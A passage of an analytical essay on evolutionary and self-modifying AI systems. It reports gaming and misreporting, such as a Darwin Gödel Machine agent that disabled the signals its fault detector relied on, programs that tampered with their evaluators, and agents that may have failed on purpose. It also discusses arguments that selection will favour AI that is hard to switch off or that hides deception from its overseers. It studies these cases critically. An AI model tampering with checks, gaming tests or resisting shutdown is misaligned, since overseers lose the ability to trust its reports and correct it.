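3. The measure's score is the average number of known mathematical ideas that these attempts rediscover.
4. Every eight rounds, a language model extracts useful subroutines from high-scoring measures and adds them to a library for later measures to use.

The known ideas come from a fixed list. For number theory, it has 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, ranging from simple properties of divisibility to Goldbach's conjecture. A second list has 67 entries about a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements. If R is 1 when a step produces something on the list and 0 otherwise, the best measure I* is the one that maximises the expected total reward:

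I* = arg max E[ Σ γᵗ R(Sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here Sₜ is the theory at step t, aₜ is the action taken, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. The measure I doesn't appear in R, so it affects the reward only through the actions it leads to.

The table gives the average number of listed ideas found per attempt from three starting points. Comprehensibility, which favours ideas that take few steps to construct, was the best handwritten measure. FunSearch is an earlier evolutionary method that works like EvoAbstract but has no library.

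| Measure | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Novelty | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Best of 64 written by GPT-4o without evolution | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Evolution made a large difference, but the library didn't clearly help. EvoAbstract beat FunSearch from only one of the three starting points. Its results there varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.5 over four runs. EvoAbstract's best average was only 13% of the list.

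From the other two starting points, EvoAbstract improved faster than FunSearch at first, then levelled off while FunSearch kept improving. Tsoukalas and colleagues call this "lock-in". The library helped the language model exploit patterns it had already found, but the model later had difficulty writing measures different enough to raise the reward further.

Lock-in is a mild form of differential persistence. Whole measures had to earn their place through the reward, but a subroutine entered the library if it came from a high-scoring measure and passed checks such as being valid code and not a duplicate. The language model then had access to it whenever it wrote another measure for that population. In the Price equation's terms, the library made transmission more faithful, which preserves good parts but leaves less variation for selection to act on. (This reading is an inference, and Tsoukalas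 and colleagues don't describe the library in evolutionary terms.)

The evolved measures also produced ratings that a mathematician would find odd. Equality is useful at the start of a theory, but some of the best measures continued to rate it far too highly, which filled the theory with redundant or empty statements. These measures survived because they still led to more listed ideas than competing measures did.

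EvoAbstract could revise the interestingness measure and the library, but not the list of answers, the construction rules or the template that turned a measure's scores into actions. A trick like H59's would therefore have been useless, because a measure would get no credit for giving the highest possible score to ideas that weren't on the list. The list also meant that a theorem new to mathematics would get no credit, just like a meaningless one. EURISKO needed no list, so it could give credit for something nobody had found before, but its heuristics could tamper with that credit.

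### An agent that disabled a fault detector

A program can also interfere with a fixed evaluator by changing the information that reaches it. This happened when Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in the language model that powered its agents. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out an invented tool use and result instead of using the tool. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, describes how an agent consequently produced a false record of successful software tests, read it later, and treated it as evidence that its code worked.

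In this run, the outer loop scored agents on how well they avoided the fault. Each agent attempted three coding tasks and could earn one point per task for showing no sign of the fault and another for using tools whenever it called the language model. The scoring code detected the fault from signals that the agent's own code produced during tool use. Agents could edit their own code, but their instructions prohibited changing the signals.

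Over 150 iterations, the search produced two high-scoring agents. One scored five of the six available points, an average of 1.67 per task, after its lineage had improved the logging of tool use and tried several ways to deal with false reports. The other scored all six after only two rounds of changes. It had disabled the signals the detector relied on, so the fault remained but went undetected.

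Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agents during self-editing. They found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible, but hiding them didn't prevent it. It is unclear whether the successful change was an attempt to cheat. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch to a different format for recording tool use. The agent could have broken the detector by accident while reorganising its records, and it would have received the same score as if it had done so deliberately.

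The scoring functions, the archive rules and the method of choosing parents stayed fixed throughout. The agent entered the archive with the highest score in the run, but its perfect score may have prevented it from having children, if the usual exclusion of perfect scorers applied. With a slightly lower score, it could have become a parent and passed on code that lacked the signals. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that agents inherit modified code, so such a failure can compound over successive rounds.

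The developers caught the problem because the archive also kept a record of every change. For future systems, Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. Lenat had used a similar solution, a protected meta-level, more than forty years earlier.

Selecting agents by score doesn't always make them more inclined to cheat. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested a lineage of agents, chosen by a numerical grade, on a type of programming task that hadn't contributed to the grade. The first agent exploited flaws in the scoring in 55% of 38 test cases, a later one in 39% and the last in 32%. An agent designed by people did so in 39%. To try to limit cheating, the researchers had separated the signal that agents optimised within a task from the one that selected between agents. Cheating fell even though nobody selected against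 it directly, but the results come from one lineage, and the researchers couldn't identify which changes caused the decline.

### Digital organisms that behaved differently under test

People had set the goal that the tampering agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared to meet. In Avida, a program used to study evolution, a researcher tried to block something that natural selection already favoured. Avida fills a computer with digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Researchers can make an organism reproduce faster if it performs a task such as adding two numbers (Discover, 2005). Organisms that evolve this ability tend to spread.

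Charles Ofria, who directed the laboratory that ran Avida, wanted to study robustness to mutation, the trait behind the survival of the flattest. Selection for faster copying interfered because organisms could succeed by copying faster without becoming more robust. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how he tried to remove this selection. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. It deleted mutants that copied faster than their parents and returned the rest to the population.

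Copying rates stayed level at first, then rose again. Ofria discovered that the test environment, unlike the normal one, always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they seemed not to reproduce, then copied themselves quickly once back in the population.

Ofria next gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because some organisms performed the speed-increasing tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of not doing it during the test, and could afterwards benefit from the task in the normal environment.

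Such a test is easy to beat when the same mutation arises repeatedly. If a mutation that evades the test half the time arises separately in ten organisms, the test catches all ten with probability (½)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so at least one will almost certainly get through. The system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, so exact copies of the survivor wouldn't be tested again, and one missed mutant was enough to let a faster lineage through.

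Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting, during the experiment, any organism that would otherwise have reproduced faster than its ancestors. This probably worked because the tracking measured the same behaviour that gave organisms an advantage. An organism can copy itself slowly in a brief test and quickly afterwards, but it can't benefit from fast copying without raising its lineage's copying rate.

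Mutation could change how the organisms behaved, including how they responded to particular inputs, but only Ofria could change the test. The faster lineages lasted by producing the right behaviour when measured. Unlike the evaluators in Harris's theorem about deception, Ofria learned from each trick.

The solution is hard to apply to a search for interesting ideas. Ofria could directly measure the reproduction rate he wanted to limit, but a designer who wants agents to pursue worthwhile mathematics has no comparable way to measure its worth. Tracking which lineages grow would show only what the search was already selecting.

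### Gaming a measure and changing it

Suppose we restore an evaluation and any records it reads to their original state, then score the same program again. The program will still do well if it found a loophole, but its score will fall if it succeeded by changing the evaluation. An Avida organism that stopped copying in response to Ofria's original inputs would pass his original test again. H59 would lose its high rating once someone restored the discoverers' true names.

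The result for the Darwin Gödel Machine agent depends on what counts as part of the evaluation. The scoring functions hadn't changed, so running them again on the same agent would still give a perfect score, but restoring the signals they relied on would expose the fault. Those signals came from code that agents could edit, but the designers had told agents to leave the signals alone, so they evidently regarded them as part of the test.

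GenProg, an evolutionary system for repairing faulty software, has produced programs that evaded their tests or tampered with them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how GenProg was given a faulty sorting program to repair. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the system compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks. That candidate would fail if someone restored the files, while the program that returned an empty list would still pass its original tests.

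Deleting the files also raised the scores of all the other candidates. In the Price equation, an equal rise for everyone creates no covariance between a trait and the number of copies it leaves, so selection wouldn't favour deleting files over leaving them alone. Changing an evaluation helps a lineage spread only if that lineage gains more than its competitors. H59 met this condition by claiming credit for itself, and the hypothetical edit met it by making judges favour their own lineage's planning tool.

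A program can exploit an evaluation very successfully while leaving it in force. In the war game, a hit to a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so that the first such hit left 100 and did not affect the ship's fighting ability. Its fleet won a national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Because the program could not rewrite the rules, they continued to determine which designs won, and the organisers could repair them.

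Loopholes therefore offer little direct support for the argument about free revision. They are further examples of Goodhart's law, whereas the argument concerns what happens to the criterion itself. Avida gives the argument some indirect support, because faster copying kept spreading despite a test designed to prevent it. However, the organisms had no influence over the test.

EvoAbstract could revise its criterion, but each new measure had to rediscover listed ideas before it was adopted. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) goes further by evolving agents together with their evaluators, the programs that judge them. However, the system promotes a new evaluator only after checking it against known answers that don't depend on any evaluator. This check is meant to prevent the drift that researchers have found when models train on their own judgements.

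H59 comes closer to free revision because no protected test kept it from changing the records. But it only falsified the information used to assign credit and did not change the rule for assigning it. H59 is evidence that a program can raise its own standing when it can alter the records used to evaluate it. Lenat doesn't report that it produced a growing family of similar heuristics, so it isn't evidence that such programs come to dominate.

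Another bug in EURISKO involved an actual criterion for what to keep. In an experiment Lenat calls "daring but ill-advised", the program created a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted. A deletion rule that covers itself can't last if the program applies it consistently, but the number of other heuristics lost first depends on the order of deletion. In a random order, EURISKO would have deleted half of the other machine-made heuristics first, on average.

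## Computing resources as the only test of survival

H59 raised its standing by falsifying the records that EURISKO used to judge it. Some researchers don't score programs at all. They give them a limited supply of processor time, storage or simulated food, and a program survives only if it can keep running or copying itself on that supply. There is no score to falsify, but someone still has to write the rules for allocating the supply.

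### Processor time and memory in Tierra

Tierra, a virtual computer full of self-copying programs, is the classic example. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, treats processor time as the programs' energy and memory as their living space. Each run began with one handwritten 80-instruction program in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. A program could write only to its own block of memory and the block reserved for its child, but it could read and run other programs' code.

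When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom. A program generally moved up a place when it caused an error, and down a place when it successfully ran one of two difficult instructions.

Programs took turns using the processor. The number of instructions a program could run per turn was proportional to its length raised to a power, p, which Ray chose. The first program needed 813 steps to make each copy after its first, or about ten steps per instruction. If other programs needed about the same, a program of length L would take 10L steps per copy and get c · Lᵖ steps per turn, where c is a constant. The number of turns it needed for each copy would be

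10L / (c · Lᵖ) = (10/c) · L^(1−p)

With p at 0, a program of 40 instructions copies itself twice as fast as one of 80. With p at 1, they are equally fast, and with p at 2, the longer program is twice as fast. The results mostly followed the value of p.

| Power | Favoured length | What happened in long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Short | Small parasites multiplied |
| 1 | Neither | Lengths stayed in the 80s for at least 178 million instructions, then jumped to 400–800 |
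| Above 1 | Long | Lengths usually rose to the upper hundreds, and in one run passed 23,000 |

The parasites, which relied on a neighbour's copying routine, arose by mutation. A program measured its length by finding the markers at its beginning and end. A single-bit mutation could turn the marker for its copying routine into an end marker, so that the program measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced a child without the routine. Where the rules favoured short programs, such a child had an advantage over its host.

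That advantage depended on how common hosts were. When hosts became scarce, parasites failed to find a copying routine, caused errors and moved towards the top of the reaper's queue. Their deaths let the hosts recover, so the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

The rules for allocating processor time and memory largely acted as an objective. Ray expected the implicit fitness function to favour programs that copied themselves using less processor time, and such programs did evolve. But the rules didn't fully determine what evolved. Much of the evolution consisted of programs finding ways to exploit one another, and the jump to 400–800 instructions happened when the rules gave no direct advantage to either short or long programs. In Packard's terms, selection was mostly intrinsic, although Ray had set the rules for allocating resources.

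### Storage as the survival test

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, apply a similar idea to a language model. They argue that a model training on its own output needs an outside test of which output is worth learning from. They propose that behaviours should survive only if their effects persist and leave further interaction possible, because rewards designed by people can be gamed. The resource is storage, which an agent could use to back up itself and its training data.

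The agent works in a network of simulated Linux systems and starts with access to one of them. Each attempt goes like this:

1. The agent writes code to learn something about its surroundings.
2. It lists strategies for gaining storage.
3. It writes and runs code for one of the strategies. If code fails here or in the first step, the agent gets up to three chances to correct it.
4. If the attempt increases the available storage, the researchers keep the whole sequence as training data.

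After collecting about 4,500 rows of data, they fine-tuned the model and let the new version continue. They ran this process on three copies of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model, and named the lineages Terese, Miri and Katalin. Until version 5, each lineage trained on all of its own earlier data. After that, Terese continued to use everything, Miri used only its three latest rounds, and Katalin used the three earlier rounds with the best results.

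The table gives the average share of total space freed in separate tests. Version 1 is the original model.

| Lineage | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | 3.1% | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| Miri | 3.4% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Katalin | 4.3% | 8.9% | 5.7% |

Every lineage ended above its starting point, although Katalin fell back after reaching 11.6% at version 10. The gains partly carried over to Windows systems, where the original model freed 3.6% of the space and the final Terese model freed 15.7%. Scores on HumanEval, a general programming test, fell slightly, from 77.6% to between 74% and 76%.

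Dodgson and colleagues regard Miri as the most important result because it improved without a growing store of data. They attribute Katalin's decline to combining strategies that had each done well in different circumstances. However, the lineages already differed by a factor of two at version 5, when their training rules were still the same. Because each rule had only one lineage, the final differences are weak evidence of which rule is best.

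### Whether programs can exploit a survival test

The paper makes the stronger claim that this kind of selection makes "proxy optimisation impossible". A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one wants. According to Dodgson and colleagues, a strategy that games the measure without helping the agent persist will use up the resource it needs and die out.

In the experiment, the agents' survival did not depend on storage. The researchers stored the models and ran the fine-tuning themselves, and each lineage had one successor per round, so no lineage could displace another. If an agent made the simulated systems unusable, the researchers' program generated new ones. The selection formula depended only on whether available storage increased. An agent could therefore free some space, make the systems unusable and continue in new ones, even though the stated rule was to preserve further interaction.

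The agents' instructions also gave them a goal, to find and free space for future backups. The survival test is itself a form of reward, because the selection rule amounts to giving each attempt a reward of 1 if storage increases and 0 if it doesn't, then training on the attempts that got 1. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) shows more generally that, under standard assumptions, an agent's survival problem can be rewritten as reinforcement learning with a particular reward function.

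One result suggests that the models may have adapted to the selection procedure. Terese's code worked on the first try 55% of the time in the third round of data collection, but never from the sixth round onwards. It usually worked after corrections. Dodgson and colleagues think the models learned to fail deliberately because error messages gave them useful information and corrections gave them more chances to experiment.

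A simpler possible explanation is that every step of a successful attempt received the same credit, including code that had failed. An attempt with no errors produced three rows of training data, while one that used every correction could produce nine, so failing code could become common in the training data without helping to free any storage. Giving credit only to code that ran successfully would help show which explanation is right. The experiment didn't include this comparison, or a lineage trained on a conventional proxy, so it doesn't test the claim that proxies become impossible.

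Programs can also satisfy a survival test in ways their designers didn't want. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes programs that evolved to survive in the table-tennis video game Pong. They found a paddle position that kept the rally going forever, with neither side scoring. The experimenters then required them to score points at regular intervals to stay alive. The programs found another position, from which they could never lose a point and occasionally won one.

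The steering experiment in *Artificial Id* followed a similar course. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near food. The controllers that spread applied a constant backward push, which kept the simulated body just within reach of food without using its sensors. A handwritten controller that used the sensors spent more of its time near food, but the constant push was easier to evolve. After the experimenter changed the world so that a constant push no longer worked well, the evolved controllers used the sensors and spent 68–86% of their time near food, compared with 40.5% for the best constant push.

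Dodgson and colleagues are right that a program can't persist by merely appearing to persist. If designers want only persistence, programs therefore have nothing to exploit, because whatever persists is what the designers wanted. But if designers also want points, steering or useful code, persistence becomes a proxy for those things, and a program can persist without providing them.

### Evolution in a world of food and water

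A project at Harvard's Kempner Institute comes closer to making resources the only test of survival. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated grid worlds with up to about 65,000 agents. Each agent had its own small neural network, which received no reward and did not learn during the agent's lifetime. Networks changed only through random mutation when an agent reproduced.

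Agents needed water, energy and biomass, the material that made up their bodies. Every action used some water and energy, and an agent could reproduce only if it had enough spare biomass for a child. Energy grew slowly on biomass lying in the landscape, while the total amounts of biomass and water stayed constant. Agents lost health as they aged or when they ran short of any resource. When an agent died, its resources returned to the square where it stood.

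In one set of worlds, the agents lived in water beside a beach. Those without a sense of direction sometimes wandered onto land, couldn't find their way back and died. Their bodies carried biomass out of the water until too little remained there to support the population. In one typical run, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. Selection acted on these agents throughout, but the population still died out because no lineage had found a reliable way to bring the biomass back.

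When agents had a compass, some evolved to travel inland, collect biomass and return to the water. This happened in all four runs at each of the three largest world sizes, in three of four at the second smallest and in two of four at the smallest. Without a compass, it happened in only one of 20 runs. In another experiment, Bejjani and colleagues divided the same total area and number of starting agents among a few large worlds or many small ones. The behaviour still appeared more reliably in large worlds, so the number of attempts alone doesn't explain the effect.

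Changing the starting population from 128 to 8,192 agents made little difference, because the available resources soon brought the populations to similar sizes. The resource rules mattered much more. When half the squares began with biomass, populations peaked at an average of 5,353 agents, compared with 1,608 when one square in sixteen did. More biomass also made journeys inland more reliable and extinction less common.

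The rules for attacks had a similar influence. In the main experiments, an attack killed every agent within reach. Halving the damage made agents attack much less often and spend more time moving and eating. This happened without any reward for peaceful behaviour, because attacking had become a less effective way to get food.

In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), published by the Kempner Institute, project leader Aaron Walsman says the aim is to learn what environments and agents need for certain behaviours to emerge. The experiments are well suited to that question, but they provide less evidence about free revision because the agents cannot inspect or deliberately change their own networks.

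### Lineages that pay for their own copies

In Tierra and the Kempner worlds, programs copied themselves without working out whether another copy was a good investment. Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, studies lineages that do make this calculation. A strategic replicator, in his definition, is an enduring lineage that:

- has a utility function and a way of making decisions;
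- controls a budget of resources, such as computing time or money;
- can create and retire copies within limits it shares with others;
- is subject to a process that shifts capacity towards better-performing lineages.

The usual measure of performance is return on compute, meaning what a lineage earns for the computing it uses. The copies may be short-lived workers, and the lineage decides how many to run and what kinds. In Harris's model, by contrast, humans grant computing resources to each program's descendants.

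One of Vallier's main results concerns the average return on compute. Let xⱼ be lineage j's share of total capacity, fⱼ its return and f̄ the average return, weighted by capacity. In the simplest case, each lineage's share grows at the rate fⱼ − f̄. The average then changes at the rate

df̄/dt = Var(f) + Σ xⱼ · dfⱼ/dt

The first term is the variance in returns, which raises the average return as in Fisher's theorem. The second is the effect of the changing population on each lineage's return. If this effect is weak enough, the average return keeps rising, and any lineage whose return is always lower than another's eventually loses its share.

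The theory assumes that total capacity is fixed, returns are bounded and change smoothly with the mix of lineages, better performers always grow faster, and new types appear rarely. The condition on the second term may be the hardest to satisfy. If two lineages offer the same service, the growth of one can lower the price both receive, so the average return may fall even as capacity moves to the better performer.

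Vallier applies the theory to attempts to give AI systems particular values. Suppose one lineage uses a tenth of its computing to have people check its work, and customers don't pay extra for this. It earns 0.9 where an otherwise identical lineage earns 1. Under the growth rule above, its share would fall from 99% to 50% in about 46 units of time. If customers paid over 11% more for checked work, its share would grow. Competition removes a value only when holding it lowers returns, which depends partly on what people will pay for.

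The kinds of agent that survive also depend on which resources are scarce. Vallier shows that the number of types in a lineage's most profitable mix is generally no greater than the number of limits that actually constrain it. Suppose a lineage has 100 units of computing and two types of agent, each using one unit. A type A agent earns 3 and a type B agent earns 2, so the lineage runs 100 of type A. Now suppose the lineage also has only 200 units of memory, and each type A agent needs three units and each type B agent needs one. Type B then returns, though no one has decided that it is valuable, because the most profitable mix is 50 of each. That mix earns 250, while either type alone would earn 200.

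Free revision would weaken the theory's assumptions. Vallier also concludes that systems that can freely change their utility functions, selection rules or means of replication can escape any stable arrangement. This result concerns what such systems can reach, so it doesn't establish how likely they are to leave a given arrangement or where they would go.

### What the designer still chooses

Even without setting an objective, whoever runs a population of agents decides what uses up resources, what brings in more and what gets deleted. If the agents can freely revise what they find interesting, these choices could affect which criteria spread. The effects in the table are inferences and assume that agents compete for a limited computing budget.

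| Rule | Criteria it would tend to favour |
|---|---|
| Charge for every use of the language model | Those satisfied by short, cheap projects |
| Charge for stored files | Those that find few results worth keeping |
| Refund the cost of failed projects | Those that favour risky ideas |
| Delete the oldest agents first | Those that lead to quick copying |
| Delete agents that cause errors | Those that favour small, cautious changes |
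| Delete idle agents | Those that always find something interesting to do |

When agents must also pass a test, a good score can make up for using more computing resources. Without a test, differences in resource use and deletion account for more of the variation in fitness. A resource rule that mattered little alongside a benchmark could then determine which search criteria become dominant. Removing the stated objective therefore shifts the designer's influence to the resource rules instead of eliminating it.

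The designer may not notice this influence, because many such rules exist for practical reasons. Ray told the University of Delaware's *Messenger* that Tierra needed a reaper because otherwise there would be no room for new programs. But the reaper also selected against errors, because error-prone programs moved up its queue. Dodgson and colleagues gave every step of a successful attempt equal credit, partly to encourage methods with several rounds of debugging, and this may have favoured code that failed on the first try.

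Designers can also use resource rules to bring back a purpose they had left out. The Pong experimenters did this by requiring programs to score points to survive, though the programs still received no reward for scoring.

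## Whether Darwinian selection favours AI that propagates itself

In Tierra or an agent archive, someone writes the rules that decide which programs get computing time, but no one does this for AI as a whole. Companies, governments and individual users, often in competition with one another, each choose which systems to run, copy or drop. Dan Hendrycks thinks this competition will act as natural selection and favour AI systems that are good at spreading themselves. His critics reply that people breed AI much as they breed dogs, and that dogs are mostly tame. The dispute matters for free revision because it depends on who chooses the traits to breed for.

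### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that ordinary commercial development will meet Lewontin's three conditions. Many developers build agents, and customers adapt them to different jobs, which supplies variation. New versions resemble old ones because developers start from existing code and models or imitate a rival's. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and datasets that worked before. People also copy some agents more than others. Web browsers went through a similar process. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and Microsoft now promotes a successor that shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome.

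Many of the traits that make an AI spread are ones buyers want, such as accuracy. But buyers can only go by what they see, so an AI that merely appears useful may spread just as well as one that is useful. For example, if people reward an AI for answers they believe to be true, it may learn to tell them what they already think.

Being hard to switch off also helps an AI persist. Hendrycks compares an AI that is simple to deactivate with one so entangled in daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. If the two kinds start out equally common, and companies retire 20% of the first and 5% of the second every year, the second makes up about 85% of those still running after ten years. This shift can happen without any customer asking for it and without either kind of AI wanting anything.

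Competition can also weaken the limits that developers put on their agents. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The two may behave identically most of the time, but the second does better whenever it can gain from an undetected crime. Building a scrupulous agent therefore doesn't solve the problem, because other developers can build less scrupulous ones and win customers away.

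Hendrycks calls the resulting agents selfish, in a sense close to the one biologists use. Selfish behaviour spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, and requires no malice or even intention. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will swallow them both. By this definition, an AI that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly too.

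Natural selection also produces helpful organisms, so Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms would protect people from AI. One is kin selection. In its standard form, a gene for helping relatives spreads if

r · b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the relative and r how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is ½, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. For two exact copies of a program r would be 1, and for a program and a person it would be about 0. Kin selection would therefore make AIs help one another and not us. Reciprocity, where each side helps because it expects something back, lasts only as long as people have something to offer. In Lo and Zhao's model, likewise, AIs stop helping people once they can restore themselves well enough.

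Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, and cites as evidence the move from programs such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to deep learning. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules. Later systems performed better, but their makers understood them less and didn't anticipate some of their abilities. This is evidence that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that AI systems are getting better at spreading themselves, as Hendrycks predicts.

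### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them: dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Because people have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, many breeds are meek and obedient. One expects selfishness in animals that survive and reproduce by their own efforts. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks establishes selection only in Lewontin's minimal sense, then draws a conclusion that holds for blind, unguided selection.

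Hendrycks ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little importance in evolutionary theory. Boudry and Friederich agree about the theory, but they think the difference is decisive for predicting which traits will evolve.

Their test of domestication is who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated if people decide which of them breed, and feral once they have escaped and choose for themselves. House cats are an in-between case, because most of them choose their own mates. By this test, AI systems are clearly domesticated so far. People decided to build and release GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

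A domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the result depends on what the breeders want, so selfishness shouldn't appear by default.

They also think AI evolution is less Darwinian than animal evolution, because engineers make large, deliberate changes and companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes lines of descent. Borrowing weakens competition between lineages, but it doesn't prevent a particular trait from spreading, because an idea that rivals imitate can become common faster than one that only descendants inherit. Hendrycks counts imitation as heredity because his definition requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones.

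Boudry and Friederich don't believe that competition between companies necessarily makes a technology more dangerous, either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers and regulators punish carelessness. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades.

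They acknowledge that AI differs from both technologies. It has far more uses, so regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and its makers don't understand its inner workings. On the second point, they reply that breeders managed for most of history without knowing how inheritance worked. They add that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when varieties of potato turned poisonous. That example counts somewhat against their argument, because nobody wanted the poison, and it came along with qualities that people did choose.

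Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, selection would favour those that resisted being switched off. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes almost the same distinction, between today's helpful language models and agents that replicate on their own.

### Evolvable AI

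The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this line is closer than Boudry and Friederich suppose, and they published their case in PNAS in April 2026. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions" can undergo Darwinian evolution. This definition is broad enough to cover an agent whose instructions evolve while the language model underneath stays the same.

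They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They consider ecosystem scenarios more dangerous because selfish copying in such settings has reliably led to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

This doesn't require great intelligence. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper from Szathmáry's institute, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. An AI that copied itself efficiently would eventually use resources that people need.

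So far this agrees with Boudry and Friederich, but the PNAS paper is much less confident about breeding. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for large ears, and neither trait affects whether the farmer stays in charge. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may well affect whether they stay in charge.

Control could erode in this way without anyone wanting it. Suppose half of all agents are highly capable, and 80% of these stay within their limits, compared with 90% of the less capable half. Overall, 85% do. Now suppose developers copy the capable agents three times as often. In the next generation the figure is

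0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 90% = 82.5%

although nobody selected for disobedience. The decline depends entirely on the assumption that capable agents are harder to control.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry disputes that assumption. Developers have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and the programs now far surpass every human player without having become any harder to control. This shows that a system can become more capable without becoming more disobedient. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent with access to a company's accounts has many opportunities to exceed its instructions.

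The two sides also classify the Darwin Gödel Machine differently. The PNAS paper lists it among techniques that are "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that it is still a form of breeding, because people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. The rules of the system's outer loop support Boudry's classification.

AI has many breeders, however, because anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. The PNAS paper points out that even if the developer bred the model to be docile, a platform may then select for engagement or for evading filters, and an adversary may select for offensive capability. Boudry answers that thousands of uncoordinated breeders also produced the dog breeds, and that an adversary who breeds a harmful AI is still breeding it.

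This is fair as far as the adversary is concerned, but the platform is a harder case. It may keep whichever agents hold people's attention without anybody deciding that agents should be manipulative. Darwin called cases like this "unconscious selection" and placed them between deliberate breeding and natural selection.

### Breeders who judge by appearances

Breeders can select only on what they can observe. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), which answers a shorter version of Boudry's criticisms, argues that tests of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers see how a system behaves but not what makes it behave that way. Such tests can miss rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of showing nothing wrong. Over a million tasks after release, the agent would fail this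 way about ten times.

An AI that hid its motives would be even harder to breed. Boudry and Friederich consider this objection nearly circular, because an AI that conceals its selfishness must already be selfish. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers ever responding effectively.

The charge of circularity applies to the argument that agents will plan to deceive their breeders, but not to the argument that selection favours looking good, because looking good requires no plan. The organisms in Avida that stopped copying themselves during Ofria's test had no motives to hide, and Harris's theorem about deception assumes only that deceiving people brings a program more resources. An AI whose reports sound more certain than the evidence justifies may win customers, and so be copied, whatever its aims.

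Boudry accepts that deception without intention can evolve but doubts that current models show it. He attributes their apparently deceptive behaviour mostly to their training on human writing, which leads them to continue a story about a rogue AI as such stories usually go. He also points out that developers retrain models when they find deception, so deceiving people does a model's lineage more harm than good. This holds only for the deception developers find, so retraining also favours models that conceal it better.

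Still, selection on appearances directly favours only AI that looks better than it is. To show that it also favours AI that seeks power, one needs a further reason why seeking power would impress the people choosing, or would keep an agent running whether or not they were impressed.

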